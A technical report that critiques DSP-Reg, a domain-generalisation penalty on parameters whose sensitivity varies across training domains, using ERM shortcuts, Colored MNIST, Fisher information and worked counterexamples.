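# Penalising parameters whose sensitivity varies across training domains

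## Background: training domains, shortcuts and gradients

Domain generalisation is the problem of training a model on data from several sources so that it works on a source it has never seen. Each source, called a domain or in some papers an "environment", is a set of examples of the same task drawn from its own distribution. For example, photographs and sketches of the same animals are two domains, as are chest scans from two hospitals. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) distinguishes this problem from domain adaptation, where the learner also gets unlabelled data from the test domain. A domain generalisation method gets no data from the test domain, so it has to assume that something stays the same between the training domains and the new one, and methods differ mostly in what they assume that is.

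One such assumption concerns the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. If a parameter matters much more in one domain than in another, it may serve a feature of that domain, and training could discourage the model from relying on it. For example, in a network that recognises animals in photographs and line drawings, a weight that responds to fur texture would affect the output a good deal on photographs and hardly at all on drawings, while a weight that responds to outlines would matter in both. In January 2026, Han, Hu and colleagues stated the idea explicitly in *DSP-Reg* and built a training penalty on it. Most of its forerunners compared gradients, which are roughly the directions in which each domain's data push the parameters. *Learning explanations that are hard to vary* (2020) introduced a mask that blocks an update when its sign differs between domains, and *SAND-mask*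 (2021) refined the mask. *When is invariance useful in an Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem ?* (2020) penalised differences between the domains' average gradients, and Ramé, Dancette and Cord (2022), in *Fishr*, matched how widely the gradients spread within each domain. Han and colleagues also name DomainDrop, which masks domain-specific neurons, and FisherTune, which uses sensitivity to choose which parameters to fine-tune.

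### Why minimising the average loss picks up shortcuts

The standard way to train on several domains is to ignore the fact that there are several. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) looks for the parameters θ that minimise

R(θ) = (1/D) · Σ_d R_d(θ)

where D is the number of training domains and R_d(θ) is the average loss, a score for how wrong the predictions are, over the examples of domain d. Nothing in the formula asks whether a feature behaves the same way in every domain. Any feature that lowers the average gets weight.

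The usual illustration comes from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019). Most pictures of cows show green pasture and most pictures of camels show desert, so a network can reach a low training error by classifying the background. It then fails on a cow on a beach. The green background is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training domains but not in general. Suppose that 80% of the cow pictures from one country show pasture, and 90% of those from another. This difference is evidence that the link between cows and grass is not fixed. The common practice of pooling and shuffling the pictures discards that evidence. The paper's method, IRM, is designed to use it by learning features for which the same classifier is best in every domain.

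Shortcuts also tend to be easy to learn. A large network can often fit its training data in many ways, and ordinary training tends to find the simpler ones, such as detecting a patch of green rather than the shape of a cow. Ramé and colleagues point to networks built to detect Covid-19 from chest scans, many of which relied on the patients' age or body position.

ERM can go wrong when the stable features leave some error that a shortcut can reduce. If the stable features predict the label perfectly, a model that uses only those features already has the lowest possible loss in every domain, so adding a shortcut cannot lower it.

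### Correlation shift and diversity shift

Domains can differ in more than one way, and the remedy depends on how they differ. *OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of shift. In a correlation shift, the relation between a feature and the label changes. For example, red ink goes with high digits in the training data and with low digits in the test data. In a diversity shift, features or styles appear in one domain and not in the other, as when a model learns from photographs, paintings and cartoons and then has to classify sketches. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) defines the two shifts in much the same way, but adds that the process that generates the data stays unchanged under diversity shift.

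Ye and colleagues also put numbers on the two. Write p and q for the distributions of two domains, and let z range over the features that do not themselves determine the label. Then

D_div = ½ ∫ |p(z) − q(z)| dz, over the z that occur in only one domain

D_cor = ½ ∫ √(p(z)·q(z)) · Σ_y |p(y|z) − q(y|z)| dz, over the z that occur in both

Both quantities lie between 0 and 1. The square root gives little weight to features that are rare in either domain. Ye and colleagues estimate the quantities on real images by training a network to tell the two domains apart and comparing the distributions of the features it has learned. In their experiments, most algorithms beat ERM on no more than one of the two kinds of shift.

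### Colored MNIST and the photo datasets

Colored MNIST is the standard test for correlation shift. Arjovsky and colleagues made it from MNIST, a collection of greyscale images of handwritten digits, as follows:

1. Give each image a preliminary label: 0 for the digits 0 to 4, and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. Flip that label with probability 0.25. The result is the final label.
3. Copy the final label to a colour code, and flip the code with probability 0.1 in one training domain, 0.2 in the other and 0.9 in the test domain.
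4. Paint the digit red if the code is 1 and green if it is 0.

Colour therefore agrees with the label 90% and 80% of the time in training and 10% of the time in the test. The colour is based on the label after the random flips, so it carries information about those flips that the digit's shape does not. Predicting the label from shape is at most 75% accurate, while predicting it from colour is 85% accurate on average in training. A network that Arjovsky and colleagues trained with ERM scored 87.4% in training and 17.1% in the test, while one given only greyscale images scored 73.0% in the test.

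For more natural data, most papers use DomainBed, the test suite that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz released with their paper. It has seven datasets. One is a version of Colored MNIST with different settings (colour agrees with the label 10%, 30% or 90% of the time), and another has rotated digits. The other five are the "photo datasets", though several of them contain drawings and paintings.

| Dataset | Domains | Images | Classes |
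|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | art, cartoons, photos, sketches | 9,991 | 7 |
| VLCS | four photo collections (Caltech101, LabelMe, SUN09, VOC2007) | 10,729 | 5 |
| Office-Home | art, clip art, product pictures, real-world photos | 15,588 | 65 |
| Terra Incognita | wildlife camera traps at four locations | 24,788 | 10 |
| DomainNet | clip art, infographics, paintings, quick drawings, real photos, sketches | 586,575 | 345 |

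Experimenters test each algorithm with a leave-one-domain-out procedure. On PACS, for example, they train on art, cartoons and photos and test on sketches, then repeat this with each of the other domains held out and average the four accuracies. For the photo datasets, training starts from a ResNet-50, a widely used image network, already trained on the large ImageNet collection. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz try 20 random settings of the learning rate and similar choices for each algorithm and test domain, and run the whole study three times.

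The experimenter then picks one of the 20 models, and the selection method affects the scores. The experimenter can test the models on held-back images from the training domains, or leave out one training domain at a time and test on it. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also report results for a third method, which uses images from the test domain itself, but they do not consider it valid because those images are unavailable in a real application. Han and colleagues select on the training domains, while the main results of Ramé and colleagues use the test domain, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

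Ye and colleagues measured the shift in PACS, Office-Home and Terra Incognita and found that diversity shift dominates in all three. Ramé and colleagues say the same of the photo datasets in general. A better score on PACS is therefore weak evidence that a method has removed a shortcut like the cow-and-grass one.

### Gradient, curvature and Fisher information

The rest of this report compares domains through derivatives of the loss. For a single training example, the gradient lists the derivative of the loss with respect to each parameter. Its k-th entry is the rate at which the loss rises as parameter k increases. The domain gradient is the average over all the examples in a domain, and the pooled gradient is the average of the domain gradients. ERM takes small steps against the pooled gradient until it reaches a stationary point, where the pooled gradient is zero. The individual domain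 gradients can be nonzero there, as long as they sum to zero.

The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and it describes the loss's curvature. Its k-th diagonal entry, H_kk, is the rate at which the slope along parameter k changes. Moving that parameter a small distance δ from a minimum raises the loss by about ½·H_kk·δ², so the loss rises faster when H_kk is larger. Ramé and colleagues point out that two domains can share a minimum and still differ in curvature. The same small change to a parameter can then have little effect on the loss in one domain but raise it substantially in the other.

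Computing a full Hessian is rarely practical. The last layer of the network that Ramé and colleagues use on DomainNet has 706,905 weights, and the Hessian of that layer alone would have about 500 billion entries. Researchers therefore often keep only the diagonal and approximate it with the Fisher information. For a model that outputs probabilities, the diagonal Fisher information of parameter k is the average of

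(∂ log p(y|x) / ∂θ_k)²

over the inputs x, with labels y sampled from the model's own predictions. It is large when a small change in the parameter changes the predicted probabilities a lot.

In practice, most people replace the sampled labels with the real ones from the dataset, which gives the "empirical" Fisher. With the usual log loss, this is the squared gradient entry averaged over the examples, and it takes little compute. DSP-Reg builds its index from this average, computed separately in each domain. Ramé and colleagues concede that theory does not fully justify the replacement. But they report that on Colored MNIST, the variance of the per-example gradients, which is closely related to the empirical Fisher, was nearly proportional to the Hessian's diagonal. The cosine similarity was above 0.996, where 1 would mean exact proportionality. They measured this at the end of ERM training,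 and it may not hold earlier.

### A two-feature example

Colored MNIST shrinks to a problem that one can solve by hand. The label y is +1 or −1, equally often. There are two features, each also +1 or −1:

- Shape, x1, equals y with probability 0.75 in every domain.
- Colour, x2, equals y with probability 0.9 in training domain A, 0.8 in training domain B and 0.1 in the test domain.

Given y, the two features are independent, and the two training domains are the same size. By the measure of Ye and colleagues, this is pure correlation shift, since both colours are equally common in every domain. D_cor is only 0.1 between A and B but 0.75 between the pooled training data and the test domain, so the training data contain a much milder version of the shift that the model will face at test time.

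The model is a logistic regression with score z = w1·x1 + w2·x2. It assigns probability 1/(1 + e^(−z)) to y = +1, and its loss on one example is ln(1 + e^(−y·z)).

To find the ERM solution, start with the pooled data, where colour agrees with the label with probability (0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85. Shape is equally reliable in both domains, so the features remain independent given y after pooling, and Bayes' rule lets their odds multiply:

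odds of y = +1 are (0.75/0.25)^x1 · (0.85/0.15)^x2

The logarithm of the odds is then x1·ln 3 + x2·ln(0.85/0.15), which has exactly the form of the score z. The average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the true ones, and only one pair of weights achieves that:

w1 = ln 3 ≈ 1.10 and w2 = ln(0.85/0.15) ≈ 1.73

Because w2 is larger than w1, the model predicts the label indicated by colour whenever the two features have opposite signs. With x1 = +1 and x2 = −1, for instance, the score is about −0.64 and the model predicts −1. Shape affects the model's confidence but never changes the predicted label.

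| Model | Domain A | Domain B | Test domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM solution, accuracy | 90% | 80% | 10% |
| ERM solution, average loss | 0.29 | 0.42 | 1.38 |
| Shape alone (w1 = ln 3, w2 = 0), accuracy | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Shape alone, average loss | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

ERM achieves its objective on the pooled training data, with an average loss of 0.35, compared with 0.56 for shape alone. Its accuracy is 85%, compared with 75% for shape alone. In the test domain, it does far worse than a coin flip, which would have a loss of 0.69.

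Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) study the same set-up in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, calling it two-bit environments and using squared loss instead of logistic loss. Their ERM predictor also follows colour and is wrong 90% of the time after the flip. It outputs 0.8889 when both features are +1, and −0.3077 when shape is +1 and colour is −1. Each output is twice the logistic model's probability of +1, minus one, so the two models make the same predictions and the failure does not depend on the choice of loss.

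The example also shows how domain gradients cancel. At the ERM solution, the derivative of the loss with respect to the colour weight w2 is about −0.043 in domain A and +0.043 in domain B. Training on A alone would raise w2 towards ln 9 ≈ 2.20, and training on B alone would lower it towards ln 4 ≈ 1.39. The derivatives with respect to the shape weight w1 also have opposite signs but are smaller, about +0.015 in A and −0.015 in B. This happens even though shape is equally reliable in both domains and w1 = ln 3 is the best value in each once w2 suits that domain. An unstable feature can thus produce opposing gradients for the weight of a stable one.

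## How a parameter's sensitivity is measured and compared across domains

In the two-feature example, the gradients from domains A and B have opposite signs for each weight at the ERM solution. DSP-Reg compares the size of such gradients and ignores their direction. It computes a sensitivity s_k for every parameter k in each training domain, and then a variation index c_k, which is large when the sensitivity differs a lot between domains.

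### Deriving the sensitivity

Han and colleagues imagine adding a little random noise to a network's inputs and parameters, then work out how much the output varies as a result. A parameter is sensitive if the noise added to it contributes a lot to that variation. The derivation has five steps.

1. Linearise the network. Small changes δx in the input and δθ in the parameters change the output f by about δf ≈ J_x·δx + J_θ·δθ. Here J_x and J_θ are Jacobians, tables of the derivatives of every output with respect to every input or parameter.
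2. Propagate the covariances. If the noise has mean zero, and the input noise is independent of the parameter noise, then Cov(δf) ≈ J_x·Σ_x·J_xᵀ + J_θ·Σ_θ·J_θᵀ, where Σ_x and Σ_θ are the covariance matrices of the two noises. Only the second term concerns the parameters, so drop the first.
3. Assume that each parameter's noise is independent of the others'. Σ_θ then contains only the variances Var(θ_k), and the second term becomes Σ_k Var(θ_k)·j_k·j_kᵀ, where j_k lists the derivatives of all the outputs with respect to parameter k.
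4. Take the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries, which is the total variance of the outputs. It equals Σ_k Var(θ_k)·‖j_k‖², with one separate term for each parameter.
5. Average each term over the inputs x of a domain.

The result is

s_k = Var(θ_k) · E[‖∂f/∂θ_k‖²]

In the two-feature model, the score z = w1·x1 + w2·x2 is linear in the weights, so the first step is exact. The derivatives of z with respect to the weights are each +1 or −1, so noise with variance 0.01 in each weight gives z a variance of 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02, half from each weight. If the two noises were correlated, z would also get a variance of 2·Cov(w1, w2)·x1·x2, with no obvious way to divide it between the weights. Han and colleagues give an upper limit for such terms in an appendix. They argue that correlations could hide a difference between domains only by cancelling it exactly, which would be a coincidence.

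The variances Var(θ_k) matter less than the derivation suggests. A network in training has only one value for each parameter, so Han and colleagues set the variance to 1. Any other value would also be the same in every domain and would cancel in c_k, which divides one sensitivity by another. DSP-Reg takes the mean squared derivative from the covariance analysis, and the domains enter the calculation only at the fifth step.

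### Output derivatives and loss derivatives

The formula for s_k resembles the diagonal Fisher information, which averages the squared derivative of log p(y|x). For a model with a single output, the chain rule gives

∂ log p(y|x) / ∂θ_k = T · ∂f/∂θ_k

where T depends on the example but not on k. In logistic regression, T is the prediction error: the label, coded as 0 or 1, minus the predicted probability. Squaring both sides and averaging gives roughly C·E[(∂f/∂θ_k)²], where C is the average of T². Han and colleagues conclude that s_k equals Var(θ_k) times the Fisher information, although the argument establishes only that the two are proportional.

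Even the proportionality depends on several approximations. One is that T is a single number. A network with several classes has one error per class, and each multiplies a different derivative, so there is no common factor to take out. Another is that T² is unrelated to the squared derivative, which fails if, for instance, a parameter has the most effect on the images where the network's error is largest.

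Han and colleagues also treat C as a constant. That is reasonable when comparing two parameters within one domain, since both have the same C. But c_k compares one parameter across domains, and C, the domain's mean squared prediction error, is higher in a harder domain.

This matters because the paper defines s_k with the derivative of the output but computes it with the derivative of the loss:

s_k ≈ average over examples of (∂loss/∂θ_k)²

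For a single output and the usual log loss, each term of this average is T²·(∂f/∂θ_k)². The loss version therefore depends on both how strongly the parameter affects the output and how wrong the model is. Ramé and colleagues show that for the bias of a final layer with one output, the average squared loss derivative is exactly the domain's mean squared error. For a weight in the same layer, it is the average of the squared error times the squared feature.

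The error term also changes during training. *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (Kunstner, Balles and Hennig, 2019) analyses least-squares regression, where the empirical Fisher weights each example by its squared error. As the model fits the data, the empirical Fisher goes to zero while the true Fisher approaches the Hessian. A network that fits nearly all its training images would therefore have tiny loss-based sensitivities everywhere, even though its outputs still depend on its parameters. According to the paper, the two Fishers are guaranteed to agree only at a minimum, and only if the model can represent the true probabilities and has enough data for its size. Kunstner, Balles and Hennig recommend drawing a label from the model's own predictions instead, which takes no more computation than using the real one. That would remove the prediction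 error from DSP-Reg's estimate, but not the model's uncertainty, which can also differ between domains.

### Squaring before or after averaging

The formula above squares the derivative for each example and then averages the squares. It takes less compute to square the gradient of a whole batch, which is already an average over examples. The two methods give different results because positive and negative derivatives cancel within a batch before the squaring.

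*Unifying Regularisation Methods for Continual Learning* (2020) gives the algebra. Let g be a domain's average derivative for one parameter, σ² the variance of single examples around g, and b the number of examples in a random batch. Then

- the average of the squared per-example derivatives is g² + σ²;
- the expected square of the batch derivative is g² + σ²/b.

With b = 32, the second quantity includes all of g² but only 1/32 of the variance. Scaling both terms equally would leave c_k unchanged, but batching shrinks only the variance, so it can change c_k. This problem disappears when the labels come from the model's own predictions, because g is then zero on average. Li, Dangel and colleagues (2025) discuss this equivalence in *Fishers for Free?* and note that it breaks down with real labels.

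People square batch gradients because computing a separate gradient for each example takes more time and memory. The usual backward pass, which computes the derivatives, sums over the examples as it runs. *ZEMA* (2026) describes an optimiser that needs per-example statistics, and attributes all its overhead to the need to keep examples separate. The computer has to stop at the end of each example instead of multiplying everything at once, and the most direct implementation stores a separate copy of every weight's gradient for each example. The simple alternative is to process the examples one at a time, but this doesn't use the hardware's ability to work in parallel.

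van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, measured what the different methods cost. The experiment used Elastic Weight Consolidation, a technique that lets a network learn new tasks without forgetting old ones by holding parameters with high Fisher information near their old values. The network learned five image tasks in a row, each with two classes from the CIFAR-10 collection.

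| How the Fisher information is computed | Extra training time | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Every possible label, all examples | 345 s | 84.9% |
| Every possible label, 500 examples | 41 s | 84.6% |
| One label drawn from the model | 190 s | 83.8% |
| Real label, squared per example | 190 s | 83.3% |
| Real label, squared per batch of 128 | 40 s | 83.4% |

Without the technique, training took 627 seconds and accuracy was 69.5%. Squaring per batch instead of per example cut the technique's extra training time by about 80%, and accuracy was practically the same. Li and colleagues found something similar with the Adam optimiser, which already keeps a running average of squared batch gradients. Using that average in place of the Fisher information changed performance little in six settings, including merging and pruning networks. Computing the Fisher information took between 2.5 seconds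 and 14 hours depending on the setting, while loading the stored average took less than a second.

These results are only mildly reassuring for DSP-Reg. The applications mostly depend on which parameters matter more than others on the same data, whereas DSP-Reg depends on the ratio between a parameter's sensitivities on different data. Adam's running average would not provide this ratio, because it combines the domains.

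It is also unclear which procedure DSP-Reg uses. Its formula averages per-example squares, but Han and colleagues say that one backward pass per mini-batch is enough, and in ordinary software that pass returns only the batch gradient. They report that training slows from 2.9 to 2.8 iterations per second and that peak memory rises from 22.9 to 24.3 GB. In the experiments they recompute c_k every second epoch (an epoch is one pass through the training data). A full extra pass each time would increase computation by about half, far more than the reported slowdown, so they must be estimating the sensitivities from a small sample or reusing gradients from ordinary training. Ramé and colleagues computed true per-example gradients with a specialised library, BackPACK, which added 2.7% to training time on PACS, but only for the last layer because the gradients for a whole ResNet-50 did not fit in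 memory.

*Unifying Regularisation Methods for Continual Learning* gets the right quantity from batch gradients while only doubling the number of passes. It takes two independent batches, subtracts a multiple of one gradient from the other and squares the difference. If the multiple is chosen to suit the batch size, the expected result is proportional to g² + σ². The constant of proportionality would cancel in c_k as long as every domain had the same batch size.

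### From sensitivity to the variation index

Write s_k(d) for the sensitivity of parameter k in domain d. With D training domains, Han and colleagues compute

mean: m_k = (1/D) · Σ_d s_k(d)

variance: v_k = (1/D) · Σ_d (s_k(d) − m_k)²

variation index: c_k = √v_k / (m_k + ε)

where ε is a small positive constant that prevents division by zero. Apart from ε, this is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation as a fraction of the mean. For two domains it reduces to the difference between the sensitivities divided by their sum. A parameter with sensitivities of 1 and 3 has c_k = 2/4 = 0.5.

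Dividing by the mean makes c_k independent of a parameter's units. Replacing θ_k with a new parameter equal to θ_k/10 makes the derivative 10 times as large, so its square is 100 times as large in every domain. The mean and standard deviation both grow by a factor of 100, and c_k stays the same. This is useful in neural networks, where multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 often leaves every output unchanged but greatly changes the raw sensitivities.

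The index is also at most √(D − 1). Since sensitivities cannot be negative, the sum of their squares is at most the square of their sum, (D·m_k)². The variance is the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean, so it is at most D·m_k² − m_k² = (D − 1)·m_k². The index reaches its maximum when a parameter has an effect in only one domain. This maximum is 1 for two domains, about 1.41 for the three training domains of PACS and 2 for the five of DomainNet, so the same value of c_k has a different meaning on datasets with different numbers of training domains. A parameter that is equally sensitive in two of three domains and has no effect in the third has an index of about 0.71.

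The index c_k depends on how the model is parameterised. Suppose a linear model has two features, u and v. In domain A, u is +1 or −1 and v is always 0. In domain B, u is always 0 and v is +1 or −1. Each feature's weight has an effect in only one domain, so both weights get c = 1. The same model can be written with two new parameters, p = (w_u + w_v)/√2 and q = (w_u − w_v)/√2, which rotates the axes by 45 degrees. The derivatives of the score with respect to p and q are (u + v)/√2 and (u − v)/√2, whose squares are ½ on every example in both domains. Both parameters therefore get c = 0, although the model's predictions are unchanged. In a deep network, where a feature may be spread over many weights, individual weights may not be the right units to compare.

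The constant ε has little effect while m_k is much larger than it. When the two are equal, ε halves c_k, and when m_k is a hundredth of ε, c_k falls to about 1% of its value without ε. This helps with parameters that do almost nothing, whose sensitivities may differ across domains only because of rounding errors. Without ε, sensitivities of 10⁻¹⁴ and 3·10⁻¹⁴ would give a c_k of 0.5.

But ε can also hide real differences. An ε of 10⁻⁸ would halve the index of a parameter whose loss derivatives were typically around 10⁻⁴. As training reduces the prediction errors, the loss version of c_k can drift towards zero even if the ratio between domains never changes. Han and colleagues plot c_k for 2,500 parameters of one ResNet-50 layer and find that most values fall substantially during training, which they attribute to growing invariance. Shrinking gradients could cause the same fall, depending on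 ε, which they describe only as small. The index also stops being independent of units once m_k is close to ε.

### The index in the two-feature example

At the ERM solution, the derivative of the score is x1 with respect to w1 and x2 with respect to w2. Both features are always +1 or −1, so the squared derivatives are 1. The output version therefore gives each weight s = 1 in both domains and c = 0.

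For the loss version, let e be the probability that the model assigns to the wrong label. The loss derivative for weight k is −y·x_k·e. Squaring it removes the signs and leaves e², whichever weight it is. There are four cases:

| Which features match the label | e | e² | Share of A | Share of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.056 | 0.003 | 67.5% | 60% |
| Shape only | 0.654 | 0.428 | 7.5% | 15% |
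| Colour only | 0.346 | 0.120 | 22.5% | 20% |
| Neither | 0.944 | 0.892 | 2.5% | 5% |

Weighting e² by the shares gives s ≈ 0.083 in A and 0.135 in B. The index is (0.1345 − 0.0834)/(0.1345 + 0.0834) ≈ 0.23 for both the stable shape weight and the unstable colour weight. This difference between domains comes entirely from the prediction error, which is larger in B because colour matches the label less often there.

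Other reasonable choices give other values, though again the same for both weights:

| Derivative that is squared | s in A | s in B | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score z | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Predicted probability | 0.017 | 0.020 | 0.07 |
| Log-probability, label drawn from the model | 0.105 | 0.113 | 0.04 |
| Loss, real label | 0.083 | 0.135 | 0.23 |

The last two rows show the true and the empirical Fisher information. Averaged over the two domains, both are 0.109, because the ERM solution gives the correct probabilities for the pooled data. Its probabilities are wrong for each domain alone, so the true and empirical values differ within each domain, as expected from the conditions of Kunstner and colleagues.

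Squaring batch gradients would separate the two weights, but in the wrong order. With batches of 32, the size used in DSP-Reg's experiments, c is about 0.15 for colour and 0.22 for shape. Colour has the larger average derivative, which at the ERM solution is the same size in both domains. This derivative therefore adds the same amount to colour's sensitivity in each domain, making the two sensitivities look more alike. With very large batches, c would be close to zero for both weights. The same would happen in any model trained on two equally weighted domains, because the domains' gradients are equal and opposite wherever the pooled gradient is zero.

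Small samples also make c_k too high on average when the domains are alike, because random error can make the sensitivities differ in either direction but c_k counts every difference as positive. With 32 examples per domain, the difference between the two loss-version sensitivities has a standard error of about 0.05, as large as the difference itself. Two samples of 32 from the same domain A would give an index of about 0.2 on average, although the true value is zero.

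A weight can get the highest possible index even when the model doesn't use its feature. For example, we can add a third feature, texture, which is +1 or −1 in domain A and always 0 in domain B, like fur that shows in photographs but not in line drawings. We assume texture is unrelated to the label, so that its ERM weight is zero and the other two weights stay the same. The derivative of the score with respect to the texture weight is the feature itself, so s is 1 in A and 0 in B. The output version therefore gives c = 1, the maximum for two domains. The loss version does too if ε is negligible, because every derivative in B is zero.

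## Whether uneven sensitivity reveals a domain-specific feature

As the texture weight shows, a high c_k doesn't prove that a model relies on a domain-specific feature. Han and colleagues think it at least shows what kind of feature the parameter encodes. In an appendix, they first claim that a parameter with a large c_k is "more likely" to encode domain-specific features, then give a short formal argument, and end by calling a large c_k a "certificate of domain-specificity".

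### The argument in the appendix

The argument uses the output version of the sensitivity, which is the average of ‖j_k(x)‖², where j_k(x) is the vector of derivatives of the outputs with respect to parameter k on input x. It has three steps.

1. Definition: parameter k depends only on domain-invariant statistics if j_k(x) = g(T(x)) for some function g and some summary T(x) of the input, and the average of ‖T(x)‖² is the same in every domain.
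2. Lemma: for such a parameter, the average of ‖j_k(x)‖² is also the same in every domain, so c_k = 0.
3. Proposition: if c_k > 0, parameter k cannot depend only on domain-invariant statistics.

The proposition follows from the lemma, but the lemma is false. The definition fixes the average of ‖T‖², whereas the sensitivity is the average of ‖g(T)‖², and g can be any function.

A model with one parameter is enough to show this. Let the score be w·T², so that its derivative with respect to w is g(T) = T². In each domain T takes one of two values with even odds:

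| | Domain A | Domain B |
|---|---|---|
| Values of T | −1 or +1 | 0 or √2 |
| Average of T² | 1 | 1 |
| Derivative, T² | always 1 | 0 or 2 |
| Sensitivity, the average of T⁴ | 1 | 2 |

The weight w satisfies the definition, yet its index is 1/3.

The definition is also so loose that every parameter satisfies it. Suppose the input is a single number x, and let T(x) be the point with coordinates 2x/(1 + x²) and (1 − x²)/(1 + x²). This point always lies on a circle of radius 1, so the average of ‖T‖² is 1 in every domain. Dividing the first coordinate by one plus the second gives back x, so anything that depends on x is a function of T(x), including the derivative for any parameter of any model. The same construction works for images, with a high-dimensional sphere in place of the circle. If the lemma were true, every parameter would have c_k = 0, including the texture weight, whose index is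 1.

A simple way to repair the lemma is to require T(x) to have the same distribution in every domain, not just the same average square. Any function of T(x) then has the same average everywhere. But hardly any parameter of an image network would qualify. For a weight in the final layer, the derivative is the value of the feature that the weight multiplies, which would have to be distributed identically in photographs and sketches. For an earlier weight, the derivative also depends on the later layers and on whatever else in the image affects them. The only parameters certain to qualify are the final layer's biases, which add a constant to each class's score and so have a derivative of 1 on every image. Even these no longer qualify if the derivative is taken of the loss, as it is when DSP-Reg runs, because their sensitivity then depends on the prediction error.

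Under the repaired definition, nearly every parameter of a real network counts as domain-specific. This fits Han and colleagues' plot, where the c_k values they sampled were relatively high and varied at the beginning of training. The network had learned only from ImageNet at that point, so these values can't reflect shortcuts it picked up from the training domains. c_k can therefore be useful only if its size matters, with worse features getting higher values.

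### Useful features with a high index

The appendix defines invariance by how often and how strongly a feature appears, but predicting labels in a new domain depends more on whether the feature keeps the same relation to the label. Ye and colleagues require a stable feature to occur in both domains and to imply the same label probabilities in both, but they allow it to be more common in one. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) makes the same distinction and warns against forcing features to have equal distributions when class frequencies differ between domains.

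For example, suppose cats make up 60% of the photographs and 20% of the sketches, and a feature is 1 on every cat and 0 on every other animal. The feature identifies cats perfectly in both domains, but the sensitivity of its final-layer weight is 0.6 in photographs and 0.2 in sketches, so c = 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. A feature that is merely stronger in one domain has the same problem. If an outline detector has values of ±2 on sketches and ±1 on photographs, the squares are 4 and 1 and c = 0.6, even if the detector is right every time.

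The loss version, which multiplies the squared feature by the squared prediction error, adds another kind of false positive: a harder domain raises it for every weight. Suppose that the typical error is 0.2 on photographs and 0.4 on sketches, whatever the value of the feature. The squares are 0.04 and 0.16. Now compare an outline feature that is equally strong in both domains with a fur feature that is twice as strong in photographs:

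| Feature | Strength in photographs | Strength in sketches | c, output version | c, loss version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outline | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Fur | 2 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |

The difference in difficulty reverses the ranking. Fur's extra strength in photographs exactly offsets the smaller errors there, so its loss version is 0.04·4 = 0.16 in photographs and 0.16·1 = 0.16 in sketches.

The method in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* has a related weakness. It penalises differences between the domains' average losses, whether they arise because the model has not yet learned a domain or because that domain's data are noisier. As a result, it can force the model to make equally bad predictions in every domain. According to the paper, invariant risk minimisation therefore has the advantage when some domains are intrinsically harder than others.

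### Shortcuts with a low index

Han and colleagues also assert the converse, that a parameter with stable sensitivity "behaves as domain-invariant". Even the repaired lemma doesn't support this, since it shows only that invariance implies equal sensitivity. The two-feature example is a counterexample, because colour gets the same index as shape in both versions. This result doesn't depend on coding the colours as +1 and −1. If red is 1 and green is 0, with a bias added to the model to compensate, colour's sensitivity halves in both domains and its index stays the same.

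The output version fails here because it doesn't use the labels. If two domains have the same distribution of inputs, every parameter of every network has c_k = 0, even if the relationship between inputs and labels differs between the domains. Suppose that cows and camels are equally common, that cows stand on grass in 80% of their pictures from one country and 90% from another, and that camels do so in 20% and 10% of theirs. Grass then appears in half the pictures from each country, so the final-layer weight of a grass detector has an index of zero.

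A network with hidden units does slightly better. In the two-feature example, shape and colour have the same sign on 70% of the examples in A and 65% of those in B. If a hidden unit had value 1 when the signs match and 0 otherwise, its outgoing weight would have a sensitivity of 0.70 in A and 0.65 in B, and an index of about 0.04. This signal is very weak and doesn't show which of the two features is unstable.

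The index therefore responds mainly to diversity shift. It also responds to changes in how common or strong a feature is, but these add nothing to either of Ye and colleagues' measures as long as the feature occurs in both domains and keeps its relation to the label. The index can miss correlation shift entirely. The loss version uses the labels, but only through the size of the prediction error, which is a common factor for both weights in the two-feature example.

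### Relative and absolute variation

The appendix also claims that ranking parameters by c_k is the same as ranking them by how much their sensitivity varies across domains. This is wrong, because c_k divides by the mean:

| Sensitivities in two domains | Variance | Mean | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 12 | 1 | 11 | 0.09 |
| 0.1 and 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The first parameter's variance is a hundred times the second's, but its index is less than a fifth as large. Han and colleagues derive the claim from a lemma that shows only that two sensitivities differ when the average squared derivatives differ. The division that makes c_k independent of a parameter's units can also give a parameter that barely affects the output a higher index than one that affects it strongly.

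### The appeal to an error bound

Han and colleagues support the penalty with a theorem from domain adaptation, which bounds the error in a test domain by the training error, the divergence between the training and test domains, and a third term, λ. They argue, without deriving it, that penalising unevenly sensitive parameters restricts the network to functions that behave consistently across domains, which reduces the "effective" divergence and tightens the bound.

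The theorem comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. Leaving out a term for the sample size, it states that for every classifier h in a class H,

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½·d + λ

Here ε_S and ε_T are the error rates in the training and test domains. Two classifiers in H may disagree more often in one domain than in the other, and d is twice the largest such difference over all pairs. The term λ is the smallest value of ε_S + ε_T that a single classifier in H can achieve. Both d and λ are properties of the whole class, so they are the same for every classifier in it. Within a fixed class, the bound is therefore lowest for the classifier with the lowest training error, which ERM already minimises.

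In the two-feature example, a model predicts from the sign of shape or the sign of colour, depending on which weight is larger, or from the opposite of one of them. Shape and colour disagree on 32.5% of the pooled training data and 70% of the test data, so ½·d = 0.375. Shape is wrong 25% of the time in both sets, so λ = 0.5.

| Features that H may use | Classifier | ε_S | ½·d | λ | Bound | Actual test error |
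|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape and colour | Colour | 0.15 | 0.375 | 0.5 | 1.025 | 0.90 |
| Shape and colour | Shape | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.5 | 1.125 | 0.25 |
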